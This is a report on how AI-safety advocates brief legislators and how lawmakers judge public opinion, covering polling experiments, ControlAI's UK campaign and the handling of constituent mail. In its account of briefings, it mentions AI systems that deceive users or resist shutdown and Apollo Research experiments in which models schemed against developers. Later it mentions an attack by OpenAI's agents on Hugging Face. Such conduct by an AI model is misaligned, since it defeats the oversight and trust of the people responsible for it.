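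Staffers' own opinions mattered more. Those who supported a policy estimated public support for it to be 17 to 36 points higher than opponents did. Researchers interviewed by the Niskanen Center also found this "false consensus effect" among influential people who do not hold elected office, but less sign of a general conservative bias. If staffers make this mistake about AI too, those who find chatbots useful at work may underestimate how many residents think the technology is moving too fast.

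Staffers who relied more on business and conservative groups than on liberal membership groups made larger errors, as did those whose members received a larger share of their contributions from the affected industries. Staffers in places with stronger unions made smaller errors.

These correlations could arise without any group misleading anyone. A conservative office may both meet more business lobbyists and assume that its voters are conservative. The researchers also acknowledge that their categories combine ideology with type of organization. They placed the National Rifle Association, which has millions of members, with the corporate and conservative groups, and every membership group in the other category was liberal.

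AI would be hard to fit into these categories. Some AI companies oppose state safety laws, while Anthropic has funded a committee that wants stricter oversight. Staff may hear different things from industry depending on which company visits.

An experiment in the same survey gives stronger evidence that the sender affects how staff read public opinion. The researchers asked staffers to imagine letters about a bill and randomly varied who had written them. When the writers were described as employees of a large local company, 62% of staffers considered the letters very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% when the writers were described only as constituents and 29% when they were described as members of a nonprofit citizens' group.

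The groups had between 17 and 36 staffers each, and the researchers did not preregister their hypotheses, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. The result is still awkward for campaigns on AI risk, which often work through nonprofits. More than a third of staffers called the letters from nonprofit members not at all representative.

Broockman and Skovron also suspect that politicians judge public opinion by the people they hear from. In 2008, Republicans were 39% more likely than Democrats to say they had contacted their House member's office, and they were especially likely to contact Republican politicians. In earlier decades, when this imbalance was absent, politicians did not show the same bias. The researchers expected that protest against the Trump administration might shrink or reverse the error, so legislators in 2026 may no longer err in the conservative direction, on AI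 or other issues.

Senior aides appear to be right that few voters will base their vote on AI. Few aides expected it to be a top issue in the midterms, and few voters called it their most important issue. Aides may still misjudge which side voters take on AI.

### Telling legislators what their voters think

If legislators want to follow their voters but misjudge what those voters want, better information should change some votes. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, tested this in New Mexico during a special legislative session in summer 2008 on the governor's spending proposals.

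1. They surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals.
2. They divided the answers by legislative district.
3. They chose half of the legislature at random and gave each of those members the results for the member's own district.
4. They compared how closely the two halves' votes matched opinion in their districts.

The comparison in New Mexico is useful because the two halves were chosen at random. Legislators who commission polls on their own probably already care more about public opinion, so comparing them with their colleagues would confuse the effect of the poll with the effect of that interest.

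Members who received their results were "much more likely" to vote in line with district opinion. Butler and Nickerson concluded that legislators want to be more responsive than they usually are, and can be if they have solid information.

They expected the effect to vary among legislators. A poll can move only legislators whose beliefs about their voters were wrong or uncertain, and only if the correction is large enough to matter to them. If a legislator believes that 70% of her district supports a proposal and a survey confirms it, she has no reason to change her vote. If the survey instead shows 40%, she may reconsider. During the special session, many members were probably wrong or uncertain about what their voters wanted, because residents had little time to form a view and write in.

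The experiment was small, with New Mexico's 112 legislators split into two groups of about 56. If about half the members would have voted with their districts anyway, a simple comparison of the two groups has a margin of error of about 19 points. The true effect would have to be roughly 26 points for that comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Small experiments that find an effect tend to overstate it, because a modest effect is detectable only when chance inflates it. The true effect may therefore be smaller than the published one.

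The district results were also imprecise. If the 10,690 respondents were spread evenly, each of the 70 House districts would have about 153, which gives a margin of error of eight points. The margin for each of the 42 Senate districts would be about six points. Legislators apparently still found these estimates worth following.

Legislators who received the results might also have told colleagues who did not, which would make the two halves more alike and hide part of the effect, a problem known as spillover. Coppock (2015) reanalyzed the experiment in *Information Spillovers* and estimated that the total effect was twice as large as Butler and Nickerson had reported. Coppock (2016) withdrew that conclusion because a coding error had treated every legislator as ideologically equally close to every other. With the error fixed, the evidence no longer showed that information had spread in a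 way that changed votes. Coppock acknowledged that the experiment was too small to settle the question. The abstract of the original article still contains the "twice as large" claim, so advocates who repeat it would be citing a withdrawn result.

Kalla (2018) was less hopeful in *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*. In a field experiment with state legislators, he found that most do not care about learning public opinion, which he says is why they misperceive it. Both findings could be true, since a legislator may ignore an offer of general polling but read a page of results on a bill she has to vote on that week.

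Other obstacles would remain even with better information. Matsusaka (2025) notes that, in earlier studies, specific policies matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, which is no better than chance for policies with two options. Misjudging voters is one cause, but parties, donors, committee chairs and a legislator's own convictions also affect the result.

### District polls on AI

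Advocates already use polls this way. García Martínez took national polling to her meetings, including a YouGov survey that ControlAI commissioned. The New Mexico experiment suggests that results from the legislator's own district could be more persuasive, particularly on AI, because legislators have had few elections or past votes from which to learn what their district thinks about safety audits or preemption.

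A legislator who already assumes that voters want AI regulated learns little from a poll showing that 75% do. She would learn more from a survey that asked about something she is likely to misjudge, such as whether her Republican voters would accept a federal law that blocks the state's own rules. The survey should also describe the bill's costs, since she has to consider how voters will feel after hearing from its opponents.

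Butler and Nickerson had no bill to promote in their New Mexico study and gave legislators the results whichever way they came out. A campaign group, however, will rarely send a legislator a poll showing that her district opposes its bill. She knows this, so even an honest poll from an advocate is weaker evidence to her than the same poll from a university. The conflicting polls on SB 1047 would give a careful aide another reason for doubt.

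An advocate can reduce that suspicion by writing the questions with an opponent, as AIPI did with Dean Ball, and by committing, before seeing any results, to release them for every district. Some of those results will help the other side, since legislators in the experiment moved toward their voters' opinion, which would mean moving away from an AI-risk bill wherever voters disliked it.

New Mexico in 2008 also differs from the places now considering AI bills. Its legislators receive no salary and had very little staff, so a free survey may have been more useful to them than it would be to legislators in Congress or California. They were voting on how to spend public money, which most residents can judge without a briefing. Many respondents to an AI poll would be hearing about the bill for the first time, so a legislator could reasonably give their answers less weight.

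Researchers could directly test whether polling data changes how legislators vote on AI by surveying districts in several states with similar bills and giving the results to a random half of the legislators. To measure a difference in voting to within five percentage points, they would need about 1,540 legislators, roughly a fifth of all state legislators in the country.

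## How advocacy groups brief lawmakers

Few groups that brief legislators publish what they say in meetings or how often it works. ControlAI, the campaign group that drafted Britain's superintelligence bill, has published both, which makes its UK campaign the best documented example of how advocates brief lawmakers on AI risk. The group also uses its reports to attract donors and volunteers, so its figures need checking against one another.

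ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. It drafts policies, explains the risk to everyone involved in passing them, and asks each person to take a public position. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), says the group began by contacting all of the UK's lawmakers. According to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, a post lgonza co-wrote for the Effective Altruism Forum, about three of the group's 9 to 15 employees worked on outreach to the UK Parliament in 2025 and early 2026.

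| Step | What ControlAI asks for | Recorded by May 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold outreach | A meeting | All UK lawmakers contacted, by the group's account | Andrea Miotti |
| Briefing | About 45 minutes, and introductions to colleagues | More than 160 meetings | lgonza |
| Sign-up | A name on a three-paragraph statement | 125 lawmakers | lgonza |
| Public statement | A speech, article or quotation in the lawmaker's own words | 20 statements | lgonza |
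| Parliamentary action | Debates, amendments, bills | Two Lords debates and one amendment | lgonza |

### Getting a meeting

García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British lawmakers, first looked for parliamentarians who had shown an interest in AI. That was slow, so she began emailing others without an introduction. She writes again to anyone who doesn't reply, because she thinks the usual reason is a full inbox. She reports that nobody has been angry about the reminders and that some people have thanked her. At the end of a meeting, she asks which colleague might also want a briefing.

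Most lawmakers drop out at this step. The UK has about 1,700, counting the Commons, the Lords and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, so roughly nine in ten had not met ControlAI by May 2026. Some of them probably doubt that AI is dangerous, and others probably never opened the email. The published figures do not separate the two, which makes it harder to estimate how many more lawmakers ControlAI could win over.

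The first supporters were the hardest to find. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez writes that early signers took a greater risk because they had no colleagues to point to. After about ten had signed, the number grew steadily with each round of briefings. Once 40 or 50 had signed, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to get.

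### What happens in the room

Two ControlAI staff usually attend a briefing. Of the 140 first briefings García Martínez had given by February 2026, 126 were with a parliamentarian and 14 were with staff only. MPs made up 42% of the total, members of the Lords 35% and members of the devolved legislatures 22%. She likes to try out new arguments on staffers, who ask more questions than their bosses and are more open about what they don't understand.

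One advocate opens with a sentence, signed in 2023 by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies, that calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority. She then hands over the list of signatories, and lawmakers reading it sometimes remark on a name they know, such as Bill Gates. She doesn't open with her own claim that AI could cause human extinction, because the lawmaker would ask how and she would have to prove it on her own authority.

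Next she explains why the signatories are worried. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but they train an AI system on data and cannot fully explain the result. Parliamentarians were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its users or resists shutdown, no engineer programmed it to. As evidence, she cites experiments by the testing organization Apollo Research, in which AI models schemed against their developers' intentions, and a newspaper article about the experiments.

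She argues for regulation mainly by comparing AI to other industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies must test a medicine before selling it, so AI companies should also have to demonstrate safety first. An opponent can accept these examples and still reject the conclusion, because inspectors know what load a bridge has to bear, but there is no agreed test for whether a general-purpose AI system is safe. Requiring proof that no one can supply would amount to a ban. ControlAI would accept that result for superintelligence, but a lawmaker who only wants better testing might not.

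She also brings press cuttings and her group's YouGov poll, in which 79% of Britons supported an AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Respondents give up nothing by agreeing that products should be safe, so the 87% figure is weak evidence of support for a particular bill.

Lawmakers often suspect that company bosses exaggerate the danger of AI to attract investors. García Martínez answers that the scientist Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the danger, and that some employees risked losing millions of dollars in shares to do the same. Lawmakers also often ask how a country that cannot keep suicide videos off the internet could control something more powerful. She replies that this is a reason to act before companies release the technology.

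One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what to do, since it was possible to go home "very aware" and still not know. She now mentions practical steps earlier in the meeting. She has found little difference between the parties, and says a lawmaker's background matters more, such as a degree in computer science or a child who works in technology.

### What a signature means

Advocates then ask the lawmaker to sign a statement. Signatories repeat the 2023 warning about extinction and praise specialized AI in science and medicine, but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They also urge the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. That promise comes from Labour's 2024 election manifesto, so Labour MPs can sign without departing from party policy, and Conservatives can sign to criticize the government.

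More than 100 lawmakers had signed ControlAI's text by February 2026, although staffers and MPs who saw an early version had told the group that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction".

Excluding signers who never had a meeting or had signed before theirs began, 48.5% of briefings led to a signature, according to lgonza. Dividing all 125 signatures by the 160 meetings would overstate the rate at 78%. The lower rate implies that at most about 78 signatures came from briefings, so at least 47 or so came by some other route. The post attributes only five to ten signatures to emails from constituents. Many of the rest may have come from lawmakers who heard about the campaign from a colleague.

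The share of briefed lawmakers who signed has also risen. In May 2025, after more than 70 briefings, García Martínez reported that one in three had signed. If about 23 of the first 70 signed and about 78 of the first 160 did, then roughly 55 of the last 90 did, or about six in ten. This estimate is rough because some lawmakers in the first group may have signed months later. ControlAI may have become better at explaining the risk, but it was also meeting more lawmakers referred by supportive colleagues, and those lawmakers were easier to persuade.

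Any such conversion rate is hard to generalize, because lawmakers who accept a meeting are probably more open to the argument than those who don't. ControlAI responds that it wrote to everyone, and that many signers had never heard of the risk before the meeting. The second point is a good one, since someone who learns of an idea and endorses it within the hour was not already a supporter. But it doesn't follow that half of the other 1,500 lawmakers would sign after the same presentation.

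Critics also object that the statement binds no one. It does not name a bill, set a threshold or mention a ban. García Martínez accepts that the group used it to build a coalition. Anyone can check a public signature, and each one shows other lawmakers that the subject is respectable. The group began asking for a prohibition once it had enough supporters.

In September 2026, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In May, 93 MPs and peers had signed the milder statement. If everyone who signed the letter had also signed the statement, about a quarter of those 93 had not signed the letter, and the share is higher if some of the letter's signers were new.

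A prominent supporter's goals can also differ from the campaign's. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat*, Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, told Ahmed (2026) that success would mean serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities, official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "guardrails". More investment in AI is not one of ControlAI's aims, and she did not mention a ban when defining success.

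Ahmed put the number of supporters at more than 125 in late July, about the same as in May. Campaigns can also lose supporters at elections. The May count of 125 included 32 members of devolved legislatures and came two days before the May 7 elections in Scotland and Wales. The Conservative Environment Network, which recruits MPs to support environmental principles, fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 general election.

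### From signatures to Parliament

Few signers are recorded as doing more than signing. According to the forum post, the briefings led to 20 public statements on extinction risk. Even if each came from a different signer, that would be only 16% of them. García Martínez also lists newspaper articles, committee questions and speeches in which MPs called for a prohibition in December 2025.

The House of Lords discussed superintelligence in two debates in January 2026, one of them on an international moratorium. In a debate on January 8, one peer urged the government to recognize that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). Those are also ControlAI's main demands.

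In March, six months before he introduced the superintelligence bill, Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency that threatened many lives, essential infrastructure or national security. The government would also have had to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Sobel drafted the amendment with ControlAI's help, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, co-sponsored it. The Commons had not considered the amendment by early May, and the cybersecurity bill moved to the Lords in June, according to its papers on the UK Parliament website.

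The amendment was much more limited than the bill that followed. A government could adopt emergency powers without believing that superintelligence is near, because a cyberattack could also require shutting down a data center. Attaching the proposal to a government bill also gave it a place in the parliamentary timetable.

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP without a government post make a short speech proposing a new law. ControlAI had posted a notice on its website inviting parliamentarians to introduce its bill. The group's own draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, provides for monitoring as well as a ban.

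Such bills rarely become law, and the government said it would not support this one. ControlAI presents it as a way for Britain to lead other countries toward a ban. A bill also forces the government to state a position. On the day Sobel introduced his bill, ministers left open narrower measures on national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026). That is a small concession, and ministers may have been planning them anyway.

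Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was due to lead a backbench debate on regulating advanced AI on November 19. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber. Backbench debates take up parliamentary time but don't change the law. Lake planned to ask for binding rules and for Britain to use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek international rules.

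ControlAI has used the same method abroad. In Canada, one employee met about 100 lawmakers in nine months. The Canadian Parliament then held hearings on AI risk, where Miotti and a colleague testified along with outside experts such as the physicist Max Tegmark. In the US, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time employees briefed 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. Nine in ten first briefings in Britain were with the lawmaker in person, while most in Congress were evidently with aides, who have more time for details but cannot sign anything.

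### What ControlAI caused

ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group "sparked" the two Lords debates and that its work led to the Canadian hearings. The forum post mostly uses the more careful word "followed", though its summary says ControlAI's team "spearheaded" the debates.

The strongest evidence of ControlAI's influence on Parliament is that it drafted the superintelligence bill and helped draft the amendment. Neither would exist in its present form without the group. There is also fairly good evidence that its briefings caused many of the signatures, since the signers had not supported the campaign before their meetings.

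The claim about the debates is weaker. The peer who spoke on January 8 said he had worried about intelligent machines since reading a book on them in his twenties, and had spoken on the subject in the Lords at that age. His concern therefore did not come from a campaign, though one may have given him allies and a reason to speak that week. In Canada, ControlAI's staff certainly testified, but the claim that the briefings led to the hearings rests on the group's own account, and parliamentary committees choose their own subjects.

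García Martínez gives two other reasons for lawmakers' growing interest. AI tools made it easy to produce sexualized fake images, which led some parliamentarians to question whether existing law was adequate, and AI was visibly improving. Events in 2026 gave lawmakers further reasons, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face.

On November 30 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. He promised to put the subject at the top of the G20 agenda, as the September letter had asked. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes his concern to conversations with the government's AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies, and cites a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*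 reports that he also told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July. ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office and organized support in Parliament, which may have made the announcement easier, but Burnham had enough reasons to make it without the group's help.

The forum post is the closest thing to an outside assessment, but it isn't independent. Its writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The writers disclose all this and concede that some lawmakers might have reached the same views unaided. They still consider ControlAI the main cause because they found no other country where a group of legislators had acknowledged the extinction risk so strongly. But Britain was already unusual before the campaign began, having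 hosted the first international summit on AI safety in 2023 and set up a government institute to test advanced models.

The writers also compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it recruited lawmakers about as fast as the quickest of them. That conclusion depends partly on the start date. They count from December 2024, but García Martínez says she began briefing parliamentarians and asking for signatures in September 2024. The table shows ControlAI's rate from each start date beside those of three of the other campaigns, calculated from the published totals.

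| Campaign | Lawmakers | Period | Per year | Staff working on Parliament | Per staff member per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI, from December 2024 | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 | 31 | lgonza |
| ControlAI, from September 2024 | 125 | 20 months | 75 | About 3 | 25 | lgonza; García Martínez |
| People's Pledge, for a vote on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3 to 5 | 17 to 29 | lgonza |
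| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1 to 2 | 22 to 45 | lgonza |
| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10 to 20 | 6 to 12 | lgonza |

ControlAI is still among the fastest, but it is no longer clearly ahead of the People's Pledge. Zero Hour may have recruited as many lawmakers per staff member, or more, although it also relied on volunteers. The campaigns also asked for different things. The Big Ask counted MPs who signed a parliamentary motion, which commits them to little, while ControlAI asked lawmakers to agree with an unfamiliar and rather alarming claim.

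The comparison covers well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so it cannot show how a typical campaign performs. The other campaigns' results are more discouraging for ControlAI, whose signatures had not changed any law by early December 2026. The Big Ask led to Britain's Climate Change Act in 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the referendum on leaving the EU. Both had strong public backing, and about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs for the Big Ask.

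### Other ways of reaching lawmakers

AI companies spend more of their effort on ministers. Between October 2024 and December 2025, UK ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI, according to the forum post. At the department responsible for AI, industry had 314 meetings, and the post gives a ratio of 8.7 industry voices for every other voice. That ratio implies about 36 meetings with everyone else, while another line in the same table gives 28, but industry had far more access by either count.

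These numbers don't show that industry changed ministers' minds, and meeting companies is part of a minister's job. But the difference in targets matters because the government largely controls Parliament's timetable. A company that persuades one minister to drop a planned AI bill doesn't need backbenchers' support, whereas ControlAI has to persuade enough of them to get ministers' attention.

Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024, according to the pseudonymous advocate Mass_Driver, quoted by García Martínez. Amazon had 126 and OpenAI had 18. Many of these lobbyists probably worked mainly on taxes, competition law or government contracts, so the total overstates the number who brief Congress on AI risk. It is still much larger than the equivalent of 1.2 people that ControlAI had in Washington.

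Mass_Driver's meetings used a narrower approach. In December 2024, at least five congressional offices were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. An office can fix a gap like that with a short bill. A warning about extinction is harder to turn into legislation, and a staffer may find it harder to repeat to the member. García Martínez would probably answer that narrow fixes leave the main danger untouched, and that lawmakers who have never heard of that danger will not look for larger fixes.

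Other groups bring legislators a bill. In California, an outside organization can sponsor a bill by proposing it, helping with the text, finding witnesses and answering questions from legislative staff, while a legislator carries it as its author. Three groups sponsored SB 1047: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth organization Encode Justice, and Economic Security Project Action, which also paid for one of the polls on the bill. Sponsors stay in contact with an office for months, through every amendment, while many of ControlAI's contacts consist of one meeting. A sponsor's influence is also easier to trace, because readers can check whether its suggestions appear in the bill.

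Some groups offer expertise without running a public campaign. The Institute for Law & AI briefed congressional staff on the proposed federal moratorium in 2025, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). One of its staff also advised the European AI Office on its code of practice for general-purpose AI. A lawyer who explains what a clause would do gives an office information it needs immediately, however the member plans to vote. The report lists these activities but does not measure their effects, and legal advice is especially hard to trace because a staffer may use it without naming the source.

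Fellowships take longer to have an effect. GovAI, an AI policy research center, hosted cohorts in both Washington and London for the first time in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. Programs such as TechCongress go further and place technical specialists in congressional offices for months at a time. A fellow can explain a bill the morning the member has to decide on it. But fellows work for the member and cannot press an outside group's demands as a lobbyist would.

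Volunteers can also brief lawmakers. PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, organizes its supporters to meet congressional offices. Torchbearer Community trains people with no advocacy experience to use ControlAI's method. Volunteers usually know less than professional advocates, but unlike a professional from another district, they can meet their own representative as voters. The results of the Torchbearer training could show whether the method works without ControlAI's staff. According to the forum post, an assessment was planned for later.

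### Experiments on emails and lobbying

None of these groups chose at random whom to brief. Political scientists have run field experiments on contacting legislators, including one on AI.

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with The Future Society, an AI policy think tank, to email more than 7,300 US state legislators, nearly all of those in office. They randomly varied whether the email made its case with a story or with expert information, and whether it stressed AI's ethical and social effects or economic and technological competition. They then recorded whether legislators engaged, for example by clicking a link or signing up for a webinar.

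Stories engaged legislators about as well as expert information did. This is surprising for such a technical subject, where one might expect legislators to want facts from specialists. The sample was large enough to make the comparison informative. If, for example, each version went to 2,000 people and a tenth of them clicked, the margin of error on the difference between two versions would be about two percentage points, so a large advantage for either would have shown up.

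For a group such as ControlAI, the experiment is mainly relevant to the first step, getting a busy lawmaker to respond. It suggests that advocates don't need to fill an opening email with technical findings. It doesn't show which approach would work better in a 45-minute meeting, where García Martínez combines the two, or whether either would change a vote, since a legislator can click on a link out of curiosity and still oppose AI bills. The email also came from a think tank offering information, and legislators might respond differently to a request to sign a statement about extinction. The Schiffs did their work before AI became a major political subject, when an email about it competed with fewer others.

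*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2024) reports four randomized field experiments in two state legislatures on whether lobbying persuades lawmakers. The lobbying had no detectable effect in any of the experiments.

A result like that can mean that lobbying does nothing or that its effect was too small for the experiment to detect. State legislatures average about 150 members. If researchers lobbied half the members of a legislature that size, the calculation used for the New Mexico experiment would give a margin of error of roughly 16 points. Combining four such experiments would reduce it to about eight points. Accounting for party and past votes can reduce it somewhat further, but a shift of two or three points, which could decide a close vote, would still be hard to detect.

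The four null results are still reason not to assume that a good meeting produces a vote. On most bills, legislators already have a party position, allies and an idea of what their voters want. Lobbying may matter more on a new subject where they have no settled view, as AI risk was for most of the parliamentarians García Martínez met. That could explain why ControlAI persuaded half of them to sign a statement while the lobbying in the experiments had no measurable effect. But signing a general statement is also much easier than changing one's vote on a bill, which could explain the difference just as well.

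ControlAI could test this itself. It plans to open offices in the remaining G7 countries, where a handful of staff could not contact every legislator at once. It could approach a randomly chosen half of a 600-member parliament immediately and the other half six months later. If a tenth of the first group accepted a meeting and half of those signed, the first group would have about 15 signatories, compared with perhaps two or three in the group not yet approached. That difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

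An effect on votes would be much harder to detect. Even if all 15 signers changed their position on a bill because of the briefing, support in the first group would rise by only five points, and the margin of error on the comparison would be about eight. A campaign could therefore change some votes in a parliament of that size without being able to prove it.

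## How legislators' offices handle messages from constituents

Briefings reach a few hundred lawmakers at most, so campaigns also ask supporters to call or write. In *The Future of Constituent Engagement*, his testimony to a House committee, the political scientist Michael Neblo (2025) reported that 22% of 1,001 US adults surveyed between August and October 2025 said they had contacted their member of Congress in the past year. He puts the true share at about one in seven, because politically active people are more likely to answer such surveys and many respondents exaggerate.

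A House district has roughly 550,000 adult citizens, so even one in seven making contact in a year means about 79,000 people, or 1,500 contacts a week if each does so once. *Writing Your Representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an estimate of 1,000 to 1,500 contacts a week per member in 2013. The post puts the current figure at perhaps 3,000 but gives no primary source.

Democrats were somewhat more likely than Republicans to report contacting their member, by 25% to 19%. This small gap might be due to chance, but there is no sign that the Republican lead of 2008 has lasted.

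### One email through a House office

How a House office handles a constituent's email depends partly on where the constituent wrote it. For example, a nurse might use an advocacy group's website to email her representative in support of the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill meant to ensure that AI companies can rein in their own systems in an emergency. Her email would probably arrive through Communicating with Congress, a separate House channel for mass mailings. This channel makes campaign mail easier to sort and perhaps easier to discount.

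That description of the channel, and most of what follows, comes from *Conducting the Heavenly Chorus* (2021). It draws on 2017 interviews with 18 senior staffers, 15 from the House and three from the Senate, by the team that ran the 2016 survey of congressional staff. Offices may have changed some details of the process since then.

1. Staff enter the email into a database, along with letters and notes of phone calls. Virtually every office buys its software from one of three companies.
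2. They check where the sender lives. Many offices use the contact details to screen out people from other districts, so if the nurse leaves out her address, her email may not count.
3. They label the email by subject and by position, for or against.
4. They add up the labels. Before a vote or a speech, staff search the database to see how many people have written and which side most of them take.
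5. They reply. When many people write about one subject, staff group the messages into a batch and send everyone a similar answer, usually setting out the member's position.

Labeling messages only "for" or "against" a bill can lose a lot of information. When Congress tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, one chief of staff sorted messages into three groups: people who wanted to keep the law, people who thought the repeal bill didn't go far enough, and people who supported the bill. With only "for" and "against", he would have combined the first two groups, which wanted opposite things. The FRONTIER Act poses the same problem, since one person may oppose it for blocking state laws and another for burdening AI companies.

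A reply from a legislator's office shows that somebody filed the constituent's message, but not that the legislator read it, and software may have helped write the reply. The New Republic's *Tommy Tuberville Brags He Talks to ChatGPT*, citing the Washington Post, reports that congressional staff use chatbots to manage constituent mail. The rules let staff draft a reply with a chatbot but forbid them to tell it who the constituent is. Most of the staffers the Post interviewed didn't know the rules. Senate staff cannot hand a whole inbox to a chatbot, because the chat tools they may use cannot independently open Senate email, according to NPR's *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* (2026).

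Members usually see only a count of constituents' messages, if anything. Some offices regularly send the member a report on the subjects that drew the most mail, and staff may mention a striking letter when they advise the member. Members are more likely to hear from constituents directly at town halls or during office hours in the district. Representative Mike Flood's office holds mobile office hours every quarter and passes concerns to the right staffer within 24 hours, according to The Fulcrum's *2026 Democracy Awards Honor Excellence Across Congressional Offices* (2026).

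Offices handle requests for help differently from messages about bills. When a constituent asks for help with a delayed federal benefit, staff open a case and ask for a signed privacy release, which gives them better evidence of the person's identity than an email about a bill would.

Even a lopsided tally of constituent messages may not affect a member's vote. One chief of staff and one legislative director told the interviewers that the "vast majority" of votes are "no-brainers", because the member's party or record already settles them. Constituent mail can matter more when a member is choosing which bills to co-sponsor, which subjects to raise, or how to vote on a bill that divides both parties. The FRONTIER Act, which began with a sponsor from each party, may divide them in this way.

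### State legislators and MPs

A state legislator may read the mail herself. New Hampshire's representatives have about 3,000 constituents each, and a member with no staff has nobody to label messages or write batch replies. A handful of emails could be most of what she hears about a bill. California's state senators each represent nearly a million people, more than a U.S. House member does, and have full-time staff, so they need a system closer to the one Congress uses.

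By convention, British MPs deal only with their own constituents, so their offices normally ask for a postal address. An MP who receives a letter about AI can forward it to the responsible minister and ask for a reply. The constituent may then get a statement of government policy, which an American writing to Congress would rarely receive.

An MP also has less use for a tally of constituents' messages. Parties tell their MPs how to vote on most government bills, and a private member's bill such as Alex Sobel's often never reaches a vote. British campaigns therefore have more reason to ask constituents to request something an MP can do alone, such as signing a statement or attending a debate.

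### What staff say influences members

The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, has surveyed their staff about constituent contact since 2004. In 2015 it asked about 190 staffers how much various kinds of contact would influence a member who had not yet reached a firm decision. The table shows some of the answers, published in *Citizen-Centric Advocacy* (Fitch, Goldschmidt and Cooper 2017).

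| Kind of contact | Staff who said "some" or "a lot" of influence |
|---|---|
| Visit from a constituent | 94% |
| Contact from someone who represents constituents | 94% |
| Individually written email | 92% |
| Individually written postal letter | 88% |
| Phone call | 84% |
| Visit from a lobbyist | 83% |
| Form email | 56% |

The order of the first six rows means little, because staff rated almost everything highly and, with 190 respondents, each figure has a margin of error of about three to five points. Only the gap between form email and the rest is large. Combining "some" with "a lot" also hides differences. In the Congressional Management Foundation's earlier survey, reported in *How Capitol Hill Is Coping With the Surge in Citizen Advocacy*, 44% of staff said individually written postal letters would have "a lot" of influence, compared with 3% for identical form letters.

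The share of congressional staff who rated constituent visits highly was 99% in 2004, 97% in 2010 and 94% in 2015. The 2015 figures are more than a decade old. The Congressional Management Foundation surveyed 138 senior staffers for its *State of the Congress 2024*, but the questions were about civility, capacity and how well Congress functions.

These figures all measure what staff say, not what members do. A congressional aide has an obvious reason to say that constituents matter more than lobbyists. The question also assumed that the member was undecided, which excludes most votes. The report's sponsors had an interest in the answer too. One was an association of association executives, whose organizations run advocacy campaigns, and the other, Broadnet, sells telephone town halls. Measuring influence would take a field experiment on votes, like the one in New Mexico.

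Staff are suspicious of form messages partly because they doubt that the senders meant to send them. In 2015, 47% believed that most campaigns of identical messages are sent without the constituents' knowledge or approval, though Fitch and colleagues describe this figure as "more than half". One chief of staff told interviewers in 2017 that his office had answered a constituent's message, and the constituent replied that he had never written. He had apparently forgotten signing a form email.

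In the 2016 survey's letter experiment, 101 staffers rated imagined letters from constituents on four-point scales. The researchers varied who had written the letters, and randomly varied how many there were (2, 20 or 200) and whether their wording was similar or different.

Staffers with 20 letters were 0.92 points more likely to mention them to the member than staffers with two. Raising the number to 200 added another 0.44 points, though chance could explain that gain. Twenty letters also scored 0.55 points higher than two on how much they would count in the staffer's advice. Going from 20 to 200 added 0.15 points, too little to distinguish from no difference. Letters with similar wording scored about half a point lower on both scales.

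If those effects simply add up, 200 similar letters would count for about 0.3 points less in a staffer's advice than 20 differently worded ones. The experiment was too small to settle that comparison, and the staffers were imagining the letters. Still, a campaign that replaces 20 personal letters with 200 copies may gain little or nothing.

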